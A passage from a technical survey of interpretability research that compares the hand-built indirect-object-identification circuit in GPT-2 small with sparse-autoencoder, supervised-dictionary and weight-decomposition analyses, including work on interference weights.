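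Larger networks may be easier to decompose in some ways. APD had more trouble with five features in two dimensions than with 40 in ten, and Chrisman and colleagues expect interference to decrease with size because larger networks have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions. The toy networks don't show how much this would offset the problems of depth and correlated inputs.

The network with the fourth-power loss is a fairer test, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim worked out its codewords without using a decomposition method. They plan to test APD and SPD on it. Their best artificial code, which assigns different neurons to the inputs than the trained network does, gave 1.12 times the trained network's error, about the same as the 1.13 for the network's own codewords with the same three-number description. A method could therefore reproduce the output well and still pick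 the wrong neurons, so the comparison will have to include the codewords themselves.

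## Published circuits examined again with sparse dictionaries

Some published circuits describe a language model's behaviour in enough detail to partly substitute for a known correct decomposition. One of the best studied is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. In 2024, researchers began to search sparse dictionaries for the information that attention heads pass to one another according to the hand-built account. These dictionaries describe activations, so they can confirm or correct the account of what a head contributes, but they give only indirect evidence about the weight matrices that produce that contribution.

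### The circuit as people derived it

Wang and colleagues label the key positions in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". IO is the indirect object, "Mary". S1 and S2 are the first and second occurrences of the subject, "John". S1+1 is the token after S1 ("went"), and END is the last token ("to"), where the model must predict "Mary". On their account, the model finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. The 26 heads that do this fall into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

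| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends to | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | Information about the name at S1 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | That the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 | The same |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Which name and which position to avoid |
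| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | The name, to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | Names | A lower score for the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Varies | In most cases a name, once the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, the replacement test that had identified the name movers. The test also works for other receivers, such as the queries of a later head, if it changes only what one head sends there directly. If the gap between the two names' scores then shrinks, the receiver was using something that head had sent.

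Starting from the queries of the name movers, Wang and colleagues used this method to find four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to S1 and less to IO, so the researchers named them "S-inhibition heads". On average, these heads put 0.51 of their attention on S2. Their output also carries information about the position of the first "John", which they can read at S2 only if earlier heads have already written it there.

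Earlier heads do this in two ways. Duplicate-token heads attend from S2 directly to S1. Induction heads attend from S2 to S1+1, which they can find because the previous-token heads have copied information about "John" onto "went". Induction heads ordinarily use this match to predict "went" again, but in this circuit their output serves as a pointer to S1. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how that works.

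The S-inhibition heads therefore send two signals: a token signal (avoid the name "John") and a position signal (avoid the place where "John" first stood). To separate them, Wang and colleagues took the outputs of these heads from altered sentences and inserted them into the original run. Random replacement names remove the token signal, and swapping the two names in the first clause inverts the position signal. The results roughly fit a sum,

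$$\text{score difference}\approx 2.31\,s_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,s_{\text{tok}},$$

where each $s$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for random names. The formula misses the six measured values by about 0.3 on average. With both signals inverted, the measured difference is −3.16, so the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Most of the position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering it in their outputs caused at least 88% of the drop that Wang and colleagues got by altering it in the S-inhibition heads.

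The remaining two classes, negative and backup name movers, complicate the account. Negative name movers work against the correct answer, perhaps to limit the loss when the model is wrong. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers when they removed all three name movers and the score difference fell by only 5%. They chose eight heads for this class using a threshold they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, but head 11.2 favours the wrong name, and head 9.7 attends to S2 and writes against it.

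### How well the hand-built circuit holds up

With everything outside the 26 heads ablated, the score difference is 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. A smaller circuit comes even closer, within 0.1 of the full model, although it leaves out the negative heads and the backup heads, which take over when others fail. Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads gave similar results in both, but a search for the worst case found sets for which the two differed by as much as 3.09.

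The circuit analysis correctly predicted a weakness in the model. If the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should make the model choose the wrong name more often. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions "Mary" again, the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the share was 0.4%.

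There is less evidence from the weights. Wang and colleagues tested the OV matrices of the name movers, but they did not check whether the QK matrices of the duplicate-token heads match identical tokens or whether the OV matrices of those heads copy position information. They also did not analyze the weights of the induction heads. Their account of the circuit mostly describes how information flows between heads, and its support comes from interventions on activations.

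The circuit also explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", which is narrower than explaining why it predicts "Mary". The model scores "Mary" above "John" in 99.3% of prompts, but gives "Mary" an average probability of only 49%, and a third word can score higher than both names. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) reports an accuracy of about 91% on its prompts, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same task with sparse features, reports 79.7%. The circuit leaves out whatever makes the model choose a name over another word, but a dictionary trained to reproduce activations has to represent that too.

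### A dictionary made from the analysts' own variables

Makelov and colleagues wanted a standard against which to judge sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They described each prompt by three attributes taken from the hand-built analysis: the indirect object, the subject and the order of the two names. They then approximated each activation $a$ as

$$a\approx\bar a+u_{\text{IO}}+u_{\text{S}}+u_{\text{order}},$$

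where $\bar a$ is the average activation over all prompts. The feature for "indirect object is Mary", for example, is the average over prompts with that indirect object, minus $\bar a$. This is a supervised dictionary, because people choose in advance what each feature stands for. Makelov and colleagues used 20,000 prompts to compute such dictionaries for the queries, keys, values and outputs of the 26 heads, and validated them on another 5,000.

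To change the indirect object from "Mary" to "Anna", Makelov and colleagues subtracted the feature for "Mary" and added the feature for "Anna". For comparison, they replaced the whole activation with one from a prompt about Anna. The two interventions led to the same prediction more than 80% of the time at every stage of the circuit they tested. Edits to the subject are weaker evidence, because the prediction often matched without any edit.

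The attributes and the heads both came from the circuit, so the supervised dictionary could hardly have contradicted it on what to look for. But three features per activation might not have been enough, and describing the prompt by its first, second and third names, which seems just as natural, gives a poor approximation. Combining each name with its order ("Mary, mentioned first"), however, gives almost the same reconstructions as keeping them separate. The activations therefore support the variables in the hand-built account but don't show that they are the only correct ones.

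### How the autoencoders compared

Makelov and colleagues trained one set of SAEs on IOI prompts and another on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. They compared both with the supervised dictionary in three tests.

The first test replaced activations with their reconstructions, and separately removed the reconstructions to see whether the model could still do the task with what remained. The SAEs trained on IOI prompts did clearly worse than the supervised dictionary but still preserved much of the behaviour. The SAEs trained on web text did worse than both.

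The second test was editing activations. For each prompt, an algorithm picked up to $k$ features to remove or add to bring the activation as close as possible to the one from the altered prompt. Makelov and colleagues didn't require the features to have a meaning, so an SAE could pass with concepts that no person had thought of. With two to six changes, the IOI-trained SAEs could reverse the order of the names and, to a small extent, change the indirect object. The supervised dictionary needed only one feature removed and one added. The web-trained SAEs often needed 32 or more changes, which sometimes replaced nearly the whole reconstruction.

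As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained more SAEs on IOI prompts but froze their decoder directions at random starting values. These did much worse than the ordinary IOI-trained SAEs and about as well as the web-trained ones. On this task, then, directions learned from web text gave no more control than random directions in an SAE trained on IOI prompts.

The third test looked for features that match a describable property, such as "the subject is John". It scored each match by

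$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the feature's active prompts that have the property and $R$ is the share of prompts with the property on which the feature is active. A score of 0.8 guarantees that both are at least 0.67. Both sets of SAEs had many high-scoring features, and the kinds of features found at each head fitted the job that Wang and colleagues had given it.

The SAEs thus matched the circuit much more closely on functional role than on the effect of interventions. These were early dictionaries, and Makelov and colleagues did not tune them exhaustively, so the shortfall may not apply to the method in general.

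### Why a variable can be missing from a dictionary

Makelov and colleagues describe two faults that matter for any comparison with a hand-built circuit. Both appear in the queries of head 10.0, one of the name movers. These queries carry the indirect object, the subject and the order of the names.

Across a wide range of training settings, the IOI-trained SAEs learned features for many individual indirect objects there but hardly any for subjects. The model uses both, since ablating either changed the score difference by about 0.5. The supervised features for indirect objects are slightly longer, and Makelov and colleagues suspected that this difference was enough to hide the subject features. When they subtracted part of the indirect-object features from the activations and retrained, more subject features appeared. Because of this effect, which they call feature occlusion, a variable missing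 from a dictionary may still be present in the model.

The order of the names has only two values, but the SAEs split it into ten or more features, each active on a small set of prompts and with no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues reproduced this splitting with artificial data drawn from two round clusters. An SAE with enough random features reached a lower training loss than one with a single feature for each cluster, so in that case the training objective favours the wrong number of features.

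They also explain that they did not simply compare feature directions because an SAE feature can be useful even when its direction differs from the supervised one. Suppose a model represents "Mary" as a long vector shared by all women's names plus a short correction for Mary. A supervised feature for "Mary" contains both parts, while an SAE may learn them separately. If the shared part has length 3, the correction has length 1 and the two are perpendicular, the cosine between the correction and the supervised feature is only 0.32. The correction is still active on exactly the right prompts, and changing two features instead of one would edit the name.

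### The same test without a known circuit

The comparison depended on years of attention to one task in one small model. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, tried to remove that dependence by finding the relevant places automatically. Their method takes pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute and estimates how much each connection between parts of the model contributes to the change in the output. For a connection that carries $e_1$ on the first prompt and $e_2$ on the second, the estimate is

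$$(e_2-e_1)\cdot\tfrac12\bigl(\nabla L(e_1)+\nabla L(e_2)\bigr),$$

where $L$ is the output measure. Using the gradient at both ends reduces the error from treating the model as linear. For example, if $L=e^2$ and $e$ rises from 1 to 3, $L$ rises by 8. The gradient at the start predicts 4 and the gradient at the end predicts 12, but their average gives 8 exactly.

Venhoff and colleagues keep the connections with the largest average scores and build supervised dictionaries at the parts that feed those connections. They then edit the activations with the supervised dictionary and with an SAE, and compare the effects on the output. To avoid training an SAE for every head, they use SAEs of the residual stream. Every head writes to the stream, so an SAE that reconstructs it well has to represent any important direction a head writes.

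Venhoff and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and report that automatic circuit discovery can find places where the attributes of a task are linearly represented. This removes the need for a hand-built circuit, but people still have to choose the attributes, which requires a hypothesis about what the model represents. Their "ground truth features" are therefore averages over categories that someone thought relevant, and an SAE that divides the task differently could score lower for that reason.

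### What the position signal refers to

The most specific correction to the IOI circuit came from a dictionary of attention outputs. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE for each attention layer of GPT-2 small. Each SAE reconstructs the outputs of all 12 heads joined end to end, just before the output matrix $W_O$. A learned direction $d_i$ therefore has one segment $d_{i,k}$ for each head $k$, and the share

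$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j\|d_{i,j}\|}$$

estimates how much of the feature comes from that head. A feature can belong to one head or be spread over several.

Wang and colleagues did not establish what the position signal contains, but guessed that it was mainly the distance between S1 and S2. They ruled out absolute position because lengthening the text before the sentence made no difference. But the swap they used to invert the signal changes several things at once. If "Mary and John" becomes "John and Mary", the first "John" moves two tokens further from the second, becomes the first name instead of the second, and comes before "and" instead of after it.

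Kissane and colleagues ablated the features of the layer 5 SAE one at a time and found three whose ablation noticeably lowered the score difference. All three were active on repeated tokens that had earlier appeared just before or after the word "and". This suggested that the signal encodes which side of "and" the repeated name was on.

They tested the idea without the SAE. At S2, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6, which contain the induction heads, with outputs from altered prompts. One set of prompts had different names, extra text at the start and extra text between S1 and S2, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". Using outputs from these prompts preserved 93% of the score difference, on a scale where 0% is the result of setting the layers' outputs to zero. Using outputs from a second set, which changed only "and" to "alongside", preserved 43%.

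The first result is strong evidence that distance isn't the main content of the signal, because the distance had changed. The second shows that the word "and" matters as well as the order of the names. It doesn't show that "and" is the whole signal, since 43% survived the change. "Alongside" also joins two names, so the model may treat it as a weaker "and". The test left the duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3 unchanged, so it applies only to the induction layers' contribution.

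Here the dictionary and the hand-built circuit agree on the signal's effect and on its location, which both trace to the layers with the induction heads. They disagree about what the signal represents. The original interventions could not settle this because their templates always joined the names with "and". The supervised dictionary had the same limitation, since its "order" attribute would look identical whether the model records "mentioned first" or "before the word 'and'".

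### Roles and links missing from the published circuit

Kissane and colleagues also inspected the ten features with the largest share in each of the 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of heads do at least two different things. The estimate rests on human judgement of a small sample of features, but they checked one case independently. Head 10.2 seemed to copy digits and also to complete web addresses, and ablating it hurt both tasks more than ablating any other head in layer 10. It is also one of the backup name movers in the IOI circuit, but that label describes only what it does on IOI prompts after an ablation, which is a small part of its behaviour.

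In another case, the features support the original selection of heads. Layer 5 contains two heads with a clear induction pattern, 5.1 and 5.5, but only 5.5 is in the circuit. Heads 5.8 and 5.9, also in the circuit, show the pattern less clearly. Features for head 5.1 mostly concerned longer repeats, where at least two tokens in a row match earlier text. On random sequences, its attention to the token that induction would predict rose from under 0.3 to over 0.7 as the repeated stretch grew longer, while head 5.5 was already at 0.7 for short repeats. In most IOI sentences, the name is the only token that repeats at S2, and head 5.5 responds to such short repeats more strongly than head 5.1 does.

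The supervised dictionary writes queries and keys as sums of features, so an attention score becomes a sum of dot products between pairs of features. Makelov and colleagues found that nearly all of these products were close to zero in head 10.0, a name mover. Two of the three exceptions were expected, since subject features in the query lowered attention to the subject and order features helped to separate the two positions. The third was a negative product between the indirect-object features in the query and the key, which means that head 10.0 also suppresses attention to the correct name. Because it suppresses both names, it has to rely on their order to tell them apart. The name movers 9.6 and 9.9 don't show this pattern.

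Makelov and colleagues traced the indirect-object information in these queries to heads 9.6 and 9.9, which write the name at END before layer 10 reads it. Wang and colleagues knew that later name movers depend on earlier ones, and the dictionary identifies part of the information that passes between them. The link could also explain some self-repair, because removing 9.6 and 9.9 would remove the suppression and leave head 10.0 freer to attend to "Mary".

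### Connections that an analyst would leave out

The supervised dictionary produced a short list of links because it has only a few features, all chosen for the task. A dictionary with thousands of features gives a much longer list. The strength of a direct connection between two features is the dot product $v_j^\top u_i$ of the direction $u_i$ that one writes and the direction $v_j$ that the other reads. Researchers call this a virtual weight because the model does not store it as a separate number. When features share dimensions, even unrelated ones have nonzero dot products. In 256 dimensions, the closest of 4,096 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.23 with any given direction.

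In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (Anthropic, 2026) define interference weights as virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features. Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs gave about 331 million virtual weights. These weights can't vary independently because they all derive from the same small matrices.

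They score each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the model's predictions,

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_x\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\bigr],$$

where $a$ lists the weight's contributions to the output scores and the variance is taken under the model's output probabilities $p$. A large weight can have almost no effect by this measure. Adding 2 to the score of a token with probability 0.00001 gives 0.00002, while adding 0.5 to the score of a token with probability 0.3 gives 0.026, over a thousand times more. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is ablated, so a negative value means the model would predict better without it.

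The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the tokenizer splits so that the final "E" follows "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output raises the prediction of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. Other paths normally outweigh it, so it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Those weights promote plausible capital-letter continuations, with "T" first and "E" second.

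The largest virtual weights are helpful for some features and misleading for others. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they helpfully raise the scores of tokens that begin Chinese characters. For a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, they point to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic-script weights down the list but leaves some harmful weights among the helpful ones. In a sample of 1,111 weights, only the most effective were consistently helpful, and the middle range contained both helpful and harmful ones.

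Two real connections can also cancel. One feature in the small model is active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive direct weights come from position in the text. Turner and colleagues found that position also reaches the feature through attention, with the opposite sign, and that the two contributions add up to a nearly constant value. The large position weights therefore explain almost nothing about when the feature is active, although someone reading only the direct weights might conclude that it depends on position. Attention signals that the text is a certain kind of code, and negative direct weights keep the feature inactive on other white space.

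A person tracing a circuit by hand rarely finds such connections. Wang and colleagues started from a behaviour and looked for the heads whose replacement changed it, so their circuit could not include a connection that never affects the behaviour. Anthropic's researchers found many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. This is why they first turned to tracing features on one prompt at a time.

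An extra link in the dictionary's description may be interference or a step that the analyst missed. The weight's effect can show which it is, but its size can't. The link from "IN" to "utions" only ever does harm. The suppression of the correct name in head 10.0 looked just as odd at first, but removing the indirect-object information from that head's queries changes the score difference. The model therefore uses this information, which makes the suppression a plausible addition to the circuit.

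Even after interference is removed, the dictionary's description can be longer than a hand-built one. Turner and colleagues studied a model with a training loss of about 3.33. Deleting the least effective 70% of its virtual weights increased loss by about 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% increased it by about 0.07. But in a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. The researchers estimate that keeping only the most helpful 2.43% would preserve 90% of the total benefit, if effects add up. That is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the model. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the same model might need far fewer connections in other units, such as parts of speech.

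Comparing the effects of removal is also harder for virtual weights than for heads. A virtual weight is a product of the model's matrices, so deleting one doesn't correspond to any edit of the original parameters. It can only be deleted in the expanded version of the model, where every connection has its own number. Parameter decompositions avoid part of this problem because their subcomponents add up to the real matrices, and each can be removed from those matrices. But the connection between two subcomponents in successive matrices is again a dot product through the residual stream, and Turner and colleagues expect the same kind of interference there. A large dot product between what one subcomponent writes and what another reads therefore doesn't establish that the model uses the connection.

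## The same circuit examined with weight components

Activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD) lets researchers look for the IOI circuit in the weights of GPT-2 small, not only in its activations. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues split each of the 72 attention and MLP matrices into 6,144 rank-one pieces, or 442,368 in total. They trained the pieces on two billion tokens of web text, using no information about the circuit. They then followed a single prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", through six heads, which cover every class in the hand-built account except the backup name movers.

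A piece's name combines a number with a letter for its matrix, so 101K in layer 8 is piece 101 of that layer's key matrix. Pieces with the same number in a layer's query, key and value matrices share one on-off switch, so 101K and 101V are active on the same tokens. As in the four-layer model, a piece can belong to several heads. For some rankings, Cao and colleagues assign an output piece to a head only if at least 25% of the squared length of its read direction lies in that head's segment. An even spread over the layer's 12 heads would put about 8% in each segment.

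### How the links are ranked

The strength of piece $c$ on token $t$ is $e_{t,c}=g_{t,c}\,v_c^\top x_t$, where $g_{t,c}$ is the switch. For an earlier piece $c_1$ and a later piece $c_2$, Cao and colleagues define the interaction score

$$\text{interact}(c_1,c_2)=\mathbb E_t\bigl[g_{t,c_2}\,e_{t,c_1}\bigr]\,(u_{c_1}\cdot v_{c_2}).$$

The first factor, the joint strength, is the earlier piece's average strength, counting only tokens on which the later piece is active. The second factor is the overlap between what the earlier piece writes and what the later piece reads. For example, a pair with an overlap of 5 but a joint strength of 0.01 scores 0.05, and a pair with an overlap of 1 and a joint strength of 0.5 scores 0.5. Pieces that are never active together score 0 however large their overlap, which removes one source of the interference described in the previous section.

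Positive and negative strengths cancel in the overlap score's average, so a link with both can look weak. A separate encoder determines whether the later piece is active, so the score measures how much the earlier piece changes the later one's strength but doesn't establish that it switches the later piece on.

For the IOI prompt, Cao and colleagues drop the average and calculate the links at particular tokens. Within head $h$, the contribution of a query piece at token $i$ and a key piece at token $j$ is

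$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,\bigl|e_{i,q}\,e_{j,k}\,(u_q^h\cdot u_k^h)\bigr| ,$$

where $u^h$ is the segment of the write direction that belongs to the head and $d_h$ is the head's dimension. Without the absolute value, these products add up approximately to the attention score. A contribution of 3 can multiply a token's attention by about 20 relative to the other tokens, or divide it by 20, because the absolute value hides the sign.

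Between layers, the calculation leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before it enters each head. Including it could change the order of the links into a piece at one token, because layer normalisation scales each coordinate separately. It also divides all coordinates by the same number, but that alone would not change the order.

### The circuit, head by head

The table lists the pieces that Cao and colleagues highlight, with labels based mainly on text examples that activate them. In all six heads, deleting the listed query and key pieces weakened the attention in the second column.

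| Head | Attention studied | Query and key pieces deleted | Pieces that write the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.11, previous-token | "went" to first "John" | 5740Q and 440Q (follows a name), 341K (names) | 5690O (follows a name), 5608O (follows "John", "James" and similar names) |
| 3.0, duplicate-token | Second "John" to first | 1178Q and 1178K ("John") | 224O (repeated names and tokens) |
| 5.5, induction | Second "John" to "went" | 164Q (names), 5897K (follows a name) | 228O (induction) |
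| 8.6, S-inhibition | "to" to second "John" | 14Q (prepositions), 101K (names and pronouns, stronger on repeats) | 223O (suppresses certain names), 260O (promotes male pronouns), 919O (promotes female pronouns), 6080O (a name comes next) |
| 9.6, name mover | "to" to "Mary" | 254Q and 122Q (contexts involving people or names), 293K (names) | 3796O (a female name comes next), 17O (a male name comes next) |
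| 11.10, negative name mover | "to" to "Mary" | 238Q, 48Q and 263Q (prepositions, verbs), 267K (names) | 60O (suppresses female pronouns), 3278O (predicts "John"), 30O (predicts male names) |

The pieces in head 3.0 fit the hand-built account closely. A "John" piece in the query matches a "John" piece in the key, and the corresponding value piece is the second-largest contributor to 224O, which marks the repetition.

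The four largest contributions to head 4.11's attention come from general-purpose pieces that are active on every token of the prompt except the first. But deleting the more specific pieces in the table had the largest effect on attention from "went" to "John". Two of these are query pieces labelled "follows a name", which is also the information that head 4.11 is supposed to add at "went". If the labels are right, an earlier layer has already written some of that information at "went". Head 2.2, the other previous-token head, is a possible source, but Cao and colleagues do not trace where the information comes from.

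Head 5.5 should use the output of head 4.11 to find "went". Cao and colleagues show a strong link from 5690O in head 4.11 to 5897V in head 5.5. However, 5897V is a value piece, and the key determines whether the head attends to "went". The key piece 5897K has the same switch but its own read direction, so a strong link to 5897V doesn't establish the link to 5897K that the circuit requires. The published numbering also varies, and 5890V and 4897V apparently refer to the same value piece.

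The next links run from heads 3.0 and 5.5 to head 8.6, whose value pieces 2861V and 101V are both active on names and pronouns. Among the pieces of head 3.0, 224O is the third-largest contributor to 2861V and the fourth-largest to 101V. Among the pieces of head 5.5, 228O is the third-largest contributor to 2861V and the largest to 101V. Both links agree with the hand-built account.

Among the output pieces of head 8.6, 223O, 260O and 6080O contribute most to the query pieces of the name mover 9.6 and the negative name mover 11.10, which also agrees with the published circuit. But 919O, which has the largest estimated effect on the answer of any output piece of head 8.6, contributes little to either set of queries. Cao and colleagues did not investigate why. 919O may affect the output by a route that the hand-built circuit leaves out.

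### What each kind of evidence supports

The most direct evidence comes from deleting query and key pieces. In head 8.6, Cao and colleagues subtracted query piece 14Q and key piece 101K from the model's own matrices and recalculated the attention pattern. Attention from "to" to the second "John" fell substantially, which supports the claim that the two pieces help produce the S-inhibition pattern on this prompt.

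This result is partly expected, however, because Cao and colleagues chose pairs with large contributions, and removing a large positive term must lower the attention score if the decomposition is accurate. They also measured only the head's attention, not the model's preference for "Mary" after the edit.

Deleting a piece from the weights also differs from switching it off. Subtracting $u_cv_c^\top$ from a matrix changes its output by $-u_c(v_c^\top x)$ on every token, including tokens where the piece was already off. The edit may therefore have effects that the decomposition does not attribute to the piece.

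For output pieces, Cao and colleagues use attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients. They attach a multiplier, initially 1, to each piece at each token and calculate how a small change in the multiplier would alter the difference between the scores of "Mary" and "John". One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for all pieces, but the effect of a small change may not predict the effect of removing a piece completely. They did not test the links between heads by deletion, so these links have weaker causal support than the attention patterns.

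The right baseline for these ranks is the number of active pieces, because inactive pieces have an attribution of zero. Each matrix has 6,144 pieces, but only 32 are active per token on average. Piece 6080O, which ranks tenth in head 8.6, is therefore in roughly the top third of the pieces that could have had an effect. The same baseline applies to links between heads, since only active pieces can contribute to them.

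Behavioural probes provide evidence from inputs other than the IOI prompt. For the induction probe, Cao and colleagues repeated a random sequence of 60 tokens and compared each piece's average strength on the second copy with its average on the first. Among the pieces assigned to head 5.5, 228O had the fifth-highest score. Pieces 729O, 665O and 350O ranked second, sixth and seventh, but had lower attribution scores on the IOI prompt.

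This probe cannot separate induction from duplicate detection, because every token in the second copy is also a repeated token. The duplicate-token probe shuffles the second copy, so the order no longer helps predict the next token. A piece that responds specifically to induction should score high on the first probe and low on the second. Piece 224O ranked first on the shuffled sequences and second on a similar test with repeated names, which is good evidence for its label. In both tests, though, all the repeated tokens come after the first occurrences, so a response to late positions could also raise the score.

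The third probe handles this better by mixing names with ordinary nouns and subtracting the increase for repeated nouns from the increase for repeated names. Piece 101V scored high on both random mixtures and six handwritten passages, while 2861V scored high only on the passages. The key piece 101K is active on the same tokens as 101V, but its strength depends on a different read direction, so it would need its own test.

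Labels based only on activating examples are the weakest evidence because they describe when a component is active, which may differ from what it contributes to a particular prediction.

### Where the pieces do not fit the account

The hand-built account of head 5.5 relies on a signal for "token after John", but the decomposition produced only one for "token following a name". Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their explanation less specific than they wanted. The difference matters because both "and" and "went" follow a name in the prompt, and the head has to attend more to "went" when the repeated name is "John" and to "and" when it is "Mary".

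A single query-key pair made of general name pieces cannot pick out the token that follows the right name. Its contribution to the attention score is the query piece's strength multiplied by the key piece's strength and a constant. If the query piece has the same sign for "John" and "Mary", the pair favours the same earlier token in both cases. It can direct attention towards tokens that follow names, but other pieces have to select among them. Deleting the pair removed the induction pattern entirely, so the pair appears to be necessary, but it doesn't fully explain the match. Head 3.0 doesn't have this problem on this prompt, since both of its pieces are specific to "John".

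Cao and colleagues also found no piece specific to "Mary" in head 9.6. The value piece with the largest attribution, 740V, is active on words for women. It promotes female names and suppresses male names, which helps the model choose "Mary" over "John" but would help "Anna" just as much. Such pieces look important because the metric compares one female name with one male name. However, the weight test by Wang and colleagues showed that name movers copy the particular name they attend to. The information about which name to copy may be spread over several pieces that Cao and colleagues did not identify.

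Head 8.6 raises a similar problem. In the hand-built account, the position signal from the S-inhibition heads matters more than the name signal, but none of the head's four output pieces has a label that refers to position. Piece 223O, which suppresses certain names, could carry part of the name signal. Two of the four have labels about gender, but gender cannot be how the model solves the task in general. Wang and colleagues drew names at random, so many of their prompts must contain two names of the same gender, and the model still almost always preferred the right name.

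An earlier study of the weights gives evidence for the position signal. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) used singular value decomposition to split each head's OV matrix into 64 rank-one pieces. They replaced the output of S-inhibition head 8.10 with a multiple of the direction that one piece writes. Depending on the multiple, a name mover head avoided attending to either the first name or the second, regardless of which name was in that position. The inserted vector contained no information about the names, so it could only have conveyed position.

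The disagreement over head 8.6 may come from the labels given to the pieces rather than the pieces themselves. Cao and colleagues could test this by comparing the write directions of their pieces with the direction Merullo and colleagues found in the same head. They could also use prompts with two male or two female names, or reverse the order of the names.

Other pieces remain only partly understood. Cao and colleagues found many that respond to tokens following a name, but only a few of these matter for the task. They suggest that this reflects either feature splitting or finer distinctions that they have not recognised. Using more pieces per matrix might produce a separate piece for "token after John", but could also produce more near-duplicates. Cao and colleagues did not examine Wang and colleagues' prompts with three unrelated names.

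### Guided search and blind recovery

Cao and colleagues describe their result as recovering the mechanisms of the IOI circuit. The circuit did not influence the training of the pieces, so the duplicate-token piece in head 3.0 is a real point of agreement. But they used the published circuit, which they call a "blueprint", to decide which heads to examine, which tokens to compare and what role to expect. They examined six of the circuit's 26 heads and ranked the links only among the pieces of those heads, so the agreement on which heads matter follows from how they chose the heads.

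The study gives no numerical agreement score, tests no control heads and does not count strong pieces outside the known circuit. It therefore cannot show whether the same procedure would have produced an equally plausible account of six other heads. Each matrix has about 32 active pieces and the labels are freely chosen, so some pieces would probably seem relevant to names or repetition by chance.

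A blind test would rank all active pieces by their effect on the answer before anyone consulted the list of heads. The 26 heads make up 18% of the model's 144, so about 18% of the strongest attention pieces would fall in them by chance. A much higher share would be evidence that the decomposition had recovered the circuit. The test should also include the MLP pieces, which Cao and colleagues trained but did not use in their IOI analysis.

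Other studies of this circuit come closer to carrying out parts of such a test. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) compares its predicted circuit with an equal number of other heads chosen at random. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) uses 256 prompts with 106 names, and its method applies to every head and pair of tokens. It counts a head as firing when more than 50% of the head's attention is on one source token, a rule that doesn't depend on the published list.

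Merullo and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they also worked with rank-one pieces of weights. For an earlier matrix $W_1$ and a later matrix $W_2$, they used the composition score

$$\frac{\|W_1W_2\|_F}{\|W_1\|_F\,\|W_2\|_F},$$

which measures how strongly the later matrix reads what the earlier one writes. With whole heads, the pairs in the known circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs. With single pieces, one piece of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head in its link to name mover 9.9. Deleting the highest-scoring piece from an S-inhibition head generally reduced the name mover's preference for the correct name by 7–14%, although head 7.3 was an exception. Random control heads did not reproduce the steering effect.

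Their search was only partly blind, since it started from a known S-inhibition piece, and they judged by eye that heads from the circuit stood out. They also found strong links to name mover 9.9 from heads outside the circuit: 6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3. Deleting the strongest piece of head 8.3 changed the name mover's preference on the IOI task by less than 0.01. On other text, this head seems to attend to words that could plausibly come next. A strong link outside the published circuit may therefore serve another behaviour, and only a test on the task can show whether the circuit is missing a part. Merullo and colleagues found no piece that stood out for the link from head 4.11 to the keys of head 5.5, so neither decomposition clearly supports that step.

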